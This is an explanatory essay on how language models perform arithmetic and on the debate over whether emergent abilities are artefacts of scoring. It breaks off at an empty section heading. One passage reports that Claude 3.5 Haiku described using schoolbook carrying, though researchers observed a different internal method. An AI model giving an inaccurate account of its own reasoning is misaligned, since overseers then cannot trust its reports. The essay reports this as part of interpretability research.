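A person adding 478 and 256 by hand starts with the units column, where 8 + 6 is 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 734.

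A language model has to write the 7 first, so it must compute the carry from the tens column before it writes any digits. In this sum that's easy, because 7 + 5 is more than 9 whatever the units digits are. If the second number is 226 instead, the tens digits add up to 9, and the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 478 + 226 is 704, but 471 + 226 is 697.

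In a sum of two numbers, the digits one column to the right are enough to tell whether there is a carry unless they add up to 9, which random digits do 10% of the time. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look ahead by just this one digit. They would then get most ordinary sums right but do worse when adding several numbers at once. With three numbers, a carry can be as large as 2, and the next column leaves it uncertain 20% of the time. With five numbers, that rises to 40%.

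*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also attributes most wrong digits to carries. A digit that is one too low probably means the model missed a carry, and one that is one too high probably means it added a carry that wasn't there. This interpretation assumes that the model adds the digits within a column correctly. It fits GPT-3's failures to carry, although GPT-3's tokens often contain two or three digits, so its "columns" are wider and less regular.

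### Numbers as positions on dials

OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders can't examine its internal computations and have studied smaller models instead. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where both numbers and the answer are single tokens, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

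At each position in the text, GPT-J holds a list of 4,096 values. When the token there is a number a, nine quantities are enough to approximate the part of the list that matters for addition. One is a itself. The others give its position on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

On the ten-mark dial, 6, 16 and 26 are all in the same place, so this dial gives the last digit. The two-mark dial separates odd numbers from even ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a helix, the shape traced by moving round a circle while moving along a straight line.

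Dials make addition simple. Adding 36 and 59 on the ten-mark dial means starting at 6 and turning nine marks, which ends at 5. On the hundred-mark dial, turning 59 marks from 36 ends at 95. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar addition module that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the answer is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4.

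To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, such as 36 + 59, then on another with a different first number. During the second run, they overwrote the model's internal values for that number with the helix for 36, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer, 95. At the best layer, the helix had about 86% of the effect of copying over all the original values, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the model's internal values did about as much damage as removing those values completely.

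The two researchers also worked out roughly where the calculation happens. Attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together at the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They could not find the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect it uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The evidence was weaker in Llama. In GPT-J, the helix described numbers less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide by 5 and round down.

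### A bag of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They looked at all four arithmetic operations and concluded that the models combine many rules of thumb, each too weak to give the answer by itself, rather than using a general method or a memorised table of answers.

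They found these rules in individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP. One neuron in Llama 3 8B activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others activate when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer.

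The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of every other part with its average, the correct answer kept 96% of its score, on a scale where 0 means averaging out the whole model. This result is limited because the selected parts included most of the MLPs, and the test used only problems the model had already got right. Within those MLPs, though, about 1.5% of the neurons per layer were enough, and the researchers matched 91% of them to a rule a person could recognise.

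When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. When the researchers switched off neurons for many of the rules relevant to a problem, accuracy collapsed.

These rules also explain some of the mistakes. Slightly more rules applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. The researchers also examined copies of Pythia saved at different points in training, and found that the rules developed gradually and didn't replace an earlier method.

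### A rough total and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, computed 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, and followed how these units influenced one another.

Haiku computed the sum along parallel paths. One path used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two results gives the exact answer without carrying a 1.

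The researchers tested this by suppressing units inside the real model. When they suppressed the one for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic doesn't say how many of Haiku's sums the explanation covers. The stand-in's output also differed from that of the real MLPs by about 22% on the company's error measure.

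When asked how it got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, which appears many times in the model's training data, but the researchers observed the model using a different method.

The unit for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the unit for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. So ordinary text can train a model to add, and OpenAI's search of GPT-3's training text for written-out sums would have missed such text.

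### Do the models have an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark say models add with an algorithm, and Nikankin and colleagues say they don't. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the rules describe what neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the two-mark dial, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 can rely mostly on the straight-line part of the helix. But some units in Haiku, such as those for sums beginning with 9, don't match any dial.

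GPT-J gets almost one two-digit sum in five wrong, whereas a procedure that turned every dial correctly would make no mistakes. "A bag of rules" therefore seems to describe these models' reliability better, even if the rules depend on an elegant way of storing numbers.

None of this work examined GPT-3, and nearly all of it concerns short numbers that fit in one token. Still, a method like Haiku's, which combines a rough total with a memorised table for last digits, would explain much of why GPT-3 did very well on short sums and badly on long ones. The rough total has to be accurate to within about five, which is easy when numbers stop at 99, but for five-digit numbers it means an error of no more than about one part in ten thousand. Nobody can check whether this is the real reason without GPT-3's parameters.

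### Why multiplication is harder

Each digit of a sum comes from two digits and a carry of at most 1. Each digit of a product can depend on many more. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. The total for column k is the carry from the column before, plus every product of two digits whose positions add up to k:

$$\text{total}_k = \text{carry}_{k-1} + a_0 b_k + a_1 b_{k-1} + \dots + a_k b_0$$

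Missing digits count as 0. The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and any digit before it carries into the next column.

For 24 × 42, one of the problems in OpenAI's test, this gives:

| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2×2 + 4×4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 2×4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

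The product 24 × 42 is 1008, which has a fourth digit only because of carries, while 24 × 41 is 984. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of digits, and a carry can be as large as 35.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right with no examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering almost every problem up to a certain size. It scored nearly 100% on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but did very badly on larger ones. Training it further, long after the scores had levelled off and at a cost of $50,000, didn't help.

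"Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality" argues that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen in training. Some digits of a product are easy to get this way. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so an answer can look plausible at both ends but be wrong in the middle.

The broader suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on problems with many steps is harder to judge from these results. A fine-tuned model might fail because it lacks the capacity for the calculation, or because training did not find the right parameters.

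### A model that can multiply but doesn't learn to

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, distinguished between these possibilities by training a tiny two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. The model got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. A twelve-layer model did no better.

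Then they trained the same two-layer design on the same problems, but with the intermediate steps written out before the answer. After each round of training, they deleted a few more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. This model got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication. The ordinary model failed because its training got stuck. It quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between, which depend on the most products. The successful model used its first layer to multiply pairs of digits and store the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer to collect the products it needed.

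Bai and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by training the model, without written steps, to predict the running total for each column as well as the digits. It reached 99% accuracy. A far bigger model can nearly match this result with ordinary training, since they also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes another small model, trained on four-digit multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to represent the carry into the next digit. Large models trained on general text don't seem to do this, possibly because nothing in their training forced them to carry systematically.

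*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks difficult only because of how models lay out the work. A child doing long multiplication on paper needs just two digits and a carry at any moment. The middle digits of a product depend on many others at once only when the steps aren't written down.

### What a scratchpad changes

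Nye and colleagues gave language models the equivalent of paper. They fine-tuned models to write out the steps of a sum before its answer, in a section of text they called a scratchpad. Its contents for 478 + 256 amount to this:

| Still to add | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 478 + 256 | 0 | |
| 47 + 25 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 + 2 | 1 | 34 |
| nothing | 0 | 734 |

For each new line, the model only has to add one column and copy the rest, so it no longer has to work out every carry before writing the first digit. A longer sum takes more lines, and each line gives the model more passes through its layers. According to Nye and colleagues, writing a carry down as a definite 0 or 1 also stops small internal errors from building up.

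They fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do these sums, but models without one failed even with a billion parameters. On longer sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad got nothing right, while those with one improved steadily with size.

GPT-3 is more than 4,000 times larger than the 40-million-parameter model that Wei and colleagues give as the smallest to benefit from a scratchpad on eight-digit sums, yet it got under 10% of five-digit sums right. A lack of parameters can't have been the only barrier. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3, unlike the smaller model, had no fine-tuning on sums and had to answer immediately, but these differences help explain its weak arithmetic.

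Scratchpads also helped with other tasks, though not as much. Nye and colleagues gave a model with 137 billion parameters four examples of evaluating a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% of new problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term. But when they fine-tuned a model on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad lowered accuracy from 10% to 5%. A model first has to learn to write the steps correctly, which takes more examples.

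Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplications with every step written out, but it still failed completely on problems larger than those in its training data. Writing out the steps lets a model carry out a procedure of any length, but doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the procedure.

### Learning an ability and eliciting it

Fine-tuning a model on 100,000 worked sums teaches it something new. Prompting it to write out its steps doesn't change its parameters, so any improvement must come from an ability the model already had. Getting a model to use such an ability is called eliciting it.

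Researchers usually elicit written steps with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the reasoning. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. That is thousands of times the 40 million parameters at which fine-tuned models began to benefit from a scratchpad. The tasks differ, so the two sizes aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that a small model can learn to write one kind of working from many examples, while only a large one learns to write out steps from general text.

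OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic without letting it write out its working, so the scores don't measure how well it could have added with the right prompt. Sutskever's remark that GPT-3 does better at maths when it writes out its reasoning suggests that the tests underestimated its ability. The improvement would probably have been limited, though. When Dziri and colleagues prompted models with worked multiplications, accuracy rose on small problems, but the benefit disappeared as the problems grew.

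Reinforcement learning can make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a new ability or is using one it already had. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers trained models on multiplication problems, only a minority of which (for example 10% or 25%) showed the steps. When the models always produced the most likely next token, they skipped the steps and got almost every problem wrong. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, some models wrote out the steps about as often as the training data did, and got the answer right when they did so. Rewarding right answers made the steps more common, and accuracy rose from about zero to 100%.

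These models had learned most of how to multiply from the worked examples, before reinforcement learning, but they rarely used it. A reader could wrongly conclude from the scores alone that reinforcement learning had taught them. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test doesn't bring it out.

### Arithmetic in 2026

Models have improved at mental arithmetic since GPT-3, but less than their other abilities would suggest. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing steps. The leading models still cannot do five-digit multiplication without written steps.

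Models do arithmetic much better when they write out the steps. In the tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, GPT-5 got few multiplications right with minimal reasoning but nearly all with maximum reasoning. Written reasoning also helps well beyond arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, rather than from more reasoning within a single pass. The length of task that models can complete without writing anything down has doubled about once a year, half the rate estimated earlier for software tasks with written reasoning.

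A model that can use a calculator or run a short program doesn't have to do the multiplication itself. Python multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, so the model only has to copy the numbers correctly and specify the right operation. Bai and colleagues point out that recent closed models that multiply well may be using such tools. This use may not be visible, so a good score doesn't prove that the model did the calculation itself.

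AI systems now prove results that mathematicians had left open, while researchers still study why language models get multiplication wrong. *Close enough?* (October 2026), a study of those errors, cites OpenAI's announcement a month earlier of a Navier–Stokes solution. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The two facts are compatible because a system that writes a proof doesn't have to reach its conclusion in one pass. It can prove an intermediate result, write it down and use it a hundred pages later, just as a model adding numbers on a scratchpad can write down a carry and use it in the next column. If a proof checker rejects a faulty step, the system can try another. If the argument needs the product of two five-digit numbers, the system can run a program, as a human mathematician would.

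## How scoring can make steady improvement look sudden

OpenAI's arithmetic tests gave GPT-3 no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring can make steady progress look sudden. They accept that large models can do sums that small ones can't, but they doubt that the change is abrupt or unpredictable.

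### Four digits that must all be right

Suppose an answer has L parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

Take three-digit addition, and treat every answer as four digits long. (About half of the answers in OpenAI's test are.) Here are three imaginary models, next to the scores of the three largest GPT-3 models:

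| Each digit right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answer right | Actual GPT-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.8% | 0.9% (6.7 billion parameters) |
| 53% | 1.9 | 7.9% | 8.4% (13 billion) |
| 95% | 0.2 | 81.5% | 80.4% (175 billion) |

From the first model to the second, digit accuracy rises by 23 points but the exact-match score rises by only 7. From the second to the third, digit accuracy rises by 42 points and the exact-match score by 74. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the first model had learned nothing about addition, although it gets digits right three times as often as random guessing would.

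Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the smooth fall in loss. The loss on one part of the answer is −ln p, so if that loss is a smooth function ℓ(N) of the model's size N, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

This curve has no jumps, but when L is large, it stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

The table fits GPT-3's scores only because its digit accuracies were calculated from them. OpenAI didn't publish how often each digit was right. The assumption that digit errors are independent is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misses the carries in 555 + 445 gets several digits wrong for the same reason, and when errors cluster, the share of completely right answers is higher than p^L.

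The bigger problem is that GPT-3 writes tokens, which often hold several digits. Nearly every four-digit number is two tokens, and many three-digit numbers are one. With L = 2, the three scores in the table would require token accuracies of about 9%, 29% and 90%, which looks much more like a sudden jump. If the answer is a single token, L is 1 and the score is just the token accuracy, so the formula can't explain a jump. Answers to two-digit additions are always single tokens, yet the score on them rose from 11.9% to 55.5% when the model's size doubled.

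Scoring could still have exaggerated that jump in another way. If a model always writes its most likely answer, the right answer can grow more likely for a long time without changing the score, until it becomes more likely than any wrong answer.

### Partial credit and larger tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the four models of the GPT-3 family that outsiders could use in early 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in the prompt. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, accuracy showed the familiar sudden jump as model size increased.

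Then they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, the expected distance for an answer of L tokens is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size.

A model that gets one sum in 10,000 right has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 2,000 problems, which would make it seem to lack the ability completely. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used larger tests, and even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if each token independently has a probability p of being right, so that an answer of L tokens is fully correct with probability p^L.

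These results show that exact-match scoring and small tests hide real progress. They are weaker evidence that progress is smooth, because the largest of the four models tested was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a sharp change could have happened anywhere in that gap. The four didn't include the 13-billion-parameter model, where OpenAI saw the jump in two-digit addition.

### Leaps in BIG-Bench and leaps made to order

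Many claims of emergence come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from about 450 researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most of the other models with reported leaps, so they studied the published scores. They reasoned that if a leap comes from the model, it should appear under any sensible scoring rule.

A formula for detecting possible leaps flagged them under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had compiled a list of leaps by hand, and more than 92% of them occurred under two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% is weaker evidence that scoring causes the leaps if most tasks use those two rules anyway.

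In a further test that avoids that problem, the researchers rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a leap. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. Small changes in probability make small changes in the Brier score, and the leaps disappeared when it was used.

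The researchers also produced apparent leaps on purpose in image models, where, to their knowledge, nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with models that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a set correctly. A scoring rule can therefore create an apparent leap on its own, though these experiments don't show that this explains any particular leap in a language model.

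In a May 2023 draft of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some" of them. They added that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

### What smoother measures had already found

A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had examined the effect of scoring on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores rose suddenly. They also measured the loss on the right answers. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to random, but the larger ones had steadily lower loss, so performance was improving with size even though the scores didn't show it.

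Dario Amodei told Patel that the probability of the right answer climbs long before the model gives that answer, which fits this finding. If the probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss on that answer would fall from 13.8 to 6.9, but exact-match accuracy would barely change. Amodei inferred that "some continuous process" was often behind a sudden change. He didn't know whether this was a weak mechanism getting stronger or one that worked badly.

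So both sides agree that models improve before the leap in scores. Wei and colleagues still called the six abilities emergent, because nothing in the falling loss indicated when the scores would rise sharply. In the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score leapt. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to the critics, Wei points to a task that involves transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This is good evidence against a pure scoring effect, because the loss should fall smoothly if scoring alone causes the leap.

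Wei and colleagues' evidence from partial credit is less convincing. They scored three of the BIG-Bench tasks with several measures that reward partly correct answers, including BLEU, and saw a leap on all of them. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU also changes sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. A perfect three-word answer can even score zero, because it contains no run of four words to match.

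Many leaps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that jumps remain even when the model makes a one-step prediction or researchers use a continuous measure, so they can't all be a mirage.

### When only the whole answer is useful

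Wei's main reply is that exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary.

Counting correct digits is a strange way to judge a sum, because it ignores the size of the error. Quanta Magazine explains partial credit by saying that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. But 978 would earn the same credit as 376, since it also has one wrong digit, even though it is 600 too high. A program that adds every column but never carries would get all the units digits right and slightly more than half of the tens and hundreds digits. It would earn a respectable partial-credit score but be unreliable at addition. Rising digit accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting closer to a correct method.

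Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that many real tasks have hurdles of this kind, especially those that involve reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and every one must be right:

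| Each step right | Whole argument right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The improvement from 95% to 99.9% may be gradual, but over that range the model goes from useless to fairly dependable. The mathematics is the same as in the digit example, and here the sudden change matters to anyone who uses the model. Even a leap that comes entirely from an all-or-nothing standard can be important if that standard is the right one for the task.

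Wei grants that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which measures will show an abrupt improvement or when. According to the blog post about hurdles, researchers often can't break a task into simpler, predictable parts until some model has solved it.

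Wei also answers two objections to the graphs. The first is that the leaps may come from plotting model size on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-3's arithmetic score still rises sharply between the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models on an ordinary scale. The second is that the curve must be smooth if researchers test enough sizes, because a model with 1,000,001 parameters can't be much better than one with 1,000,000. Wei accepts that this may be true, but replies that the rise still can't be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

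### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that researchers should plot scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. If loss determines what a model can do, thresholds in size result from thresholds in loss.

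The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They were tested repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. Those four were MMLU's exam questions, a similar set in Chinese, and GSM8K's maths word problems in English and in Chinese. Berti and colleagues describe the improvement after the threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". Their graphs are evidence that learning starts at a certain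 point, but not that scores then jump.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring. On the two sets of exam questions, they measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score as well as accuracy. Like accuracy, the probability began to rise only past the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement isn't learning. A model that gives option A 100% on every four-option question has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of learning.

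The same objection applies to the LaMDA jumps that disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues, who had to guess how the scores had been adjusted for the number of options, estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than giving every option equal probability. If so, the smaller models improved with size mostly by becoming less overconfident. Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong options fell along with the loss on the right one, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

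This is the best evidence in the debate that some thresholds remain when the measure changes. It is weaker for arithmetic, because Du and colleagues reported the continuous measures only for the exam questions and scored the maths problems by exact match. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to GPT-3, since loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Nor could they confirm the threshold in other developers' models, because the largest model in one open series never did better than guessing on MMLU, and Meta hadn't released the partly trained versions of another series.

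*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on recalling sequences from the prompt. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence, but models of nearly all sizes learned it at about the same loss.

### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and other researchers traced how a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests.

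The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives the right option among all possible continuations. The next step divides this by the total probability of the options on offer, and the last gives 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't. At each step, the researchers measured how strongly each question's result correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step, 40% after the division, and even fewer after the last step.

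The division makes scores much harder to predict because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5. A forecaster who knew only that the right option would reach 0.4 couldn't tell which would happen. These errors don't cancel out over many questions either, because the score depends on which wrong options the probability moves to.

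Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, didn't restore predictability, because the score also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options. This qualifies the earlier paper's advice that continuous measures are probably better for forecasting.

Averaging over questions can hide progress too. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) scored 56 models with a version of the Brier score based only on the right option's share of the probability. With this measure, scores on a set of Persian questions rose smoothly instead of leaping, but scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench's arithmetic questions still rose sharply.

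Sorting the questions by difficulty showed two opposite trends in the flat stretch before the rise. As models grew, they first got worse at the hardest questions and then better. On the easiest, they improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one. On a question like this, a model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

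Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them, so the sorting may have produced some of the pattern. Their result still shows that a flat average can hide large changes on individual questions.

### One training run per size

OpenAI's results contain one model of each size, so an unusually good or bad training run could look like an effect of scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by training small addition models hundreds of times at each size, with different random starting values. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

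At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden improvement. On a different task, some choices of starting values even produced improvement in a straight line.

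To rule out a scoring effect, the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The results still fell into two groups. Losses also fell into two groups when the researchers randomised part of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retrained each version on news mixed with MMLU questions. Some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others didn't. All 80 versions of a model three times larger learned to do so.

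These results contradict a simple version of each side's case. The difference between success and failure was real, so better scoring didn't remove it. But the size at which one series of models first succeeds depends partly on luck, and models well below the size where most runs succeeded could learn the addition task. Nobody knows whether a second GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters would also have failed at two-digit addition.

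### What the length of an answer can't explain

Answer length is probably not the main reason for late leaps, because tasks with answers of similar length can improve by very different amounts. Two-digit multiplication and three-digit addition both have answers of mostly three or four digits. Between the 6.7-billion-parameter model and the 175-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 6.1% to 29.2% in multiplication and from 0.9% to 80.4% in addition. If every answer had four independent digits, digit accuracy p would have risen from 50% to 74% in multiplication and from 31% to 95% in addition. The length L is the same for both, so the difference is in p, and the formula doesn't explain why p rises.

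The value of p also depends on how long the numbers are, since GPT-3's accuracy fell much more from three-digit to four-digit sums than one extra digit in the answer would explain.

Even the improvement in p wasn't steady. According to the formula, the total loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the exact-match score. For three-digit addition, this loss fell by a quarter, from about 6.2 to 4.7, over the nearly six doublings in size between the smallest GPT-3 model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters. It then fell by almost half, to 2.5, with the next doubling. By comparison, the average loss on ordinary text falls by only about 5% per doubling. The addition figures don't depend on L. They are rough, because the smallest models got only a handful of sums right, but they suggest that something besides scoring changed at around 13 billion parameters.

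Researchers now mostly accept that scoring explains some reported leaps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal activity during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one case in which several continuous measures changed abruptly together.

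*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone claiming an emergent ability first try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompt and remove its examples, and look for internal changes that come before the sudden improvement. Passing these checks makes the sudden improvement more credible, but doesn't explain why a larger model learned to carry digits reliably when a smaller one didn't.

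## Why larger models learn what smaller ones miss

A model far smaller than any in the GPT-3 series can learn three-digit addition from well-chosen examples, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain why most models in the series failed at it. Researchers have proposed several partly compatible explanations for why the largest models learned addition from ordinary text when the smaller ones didn't.

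### Small jumps in a smooth curve

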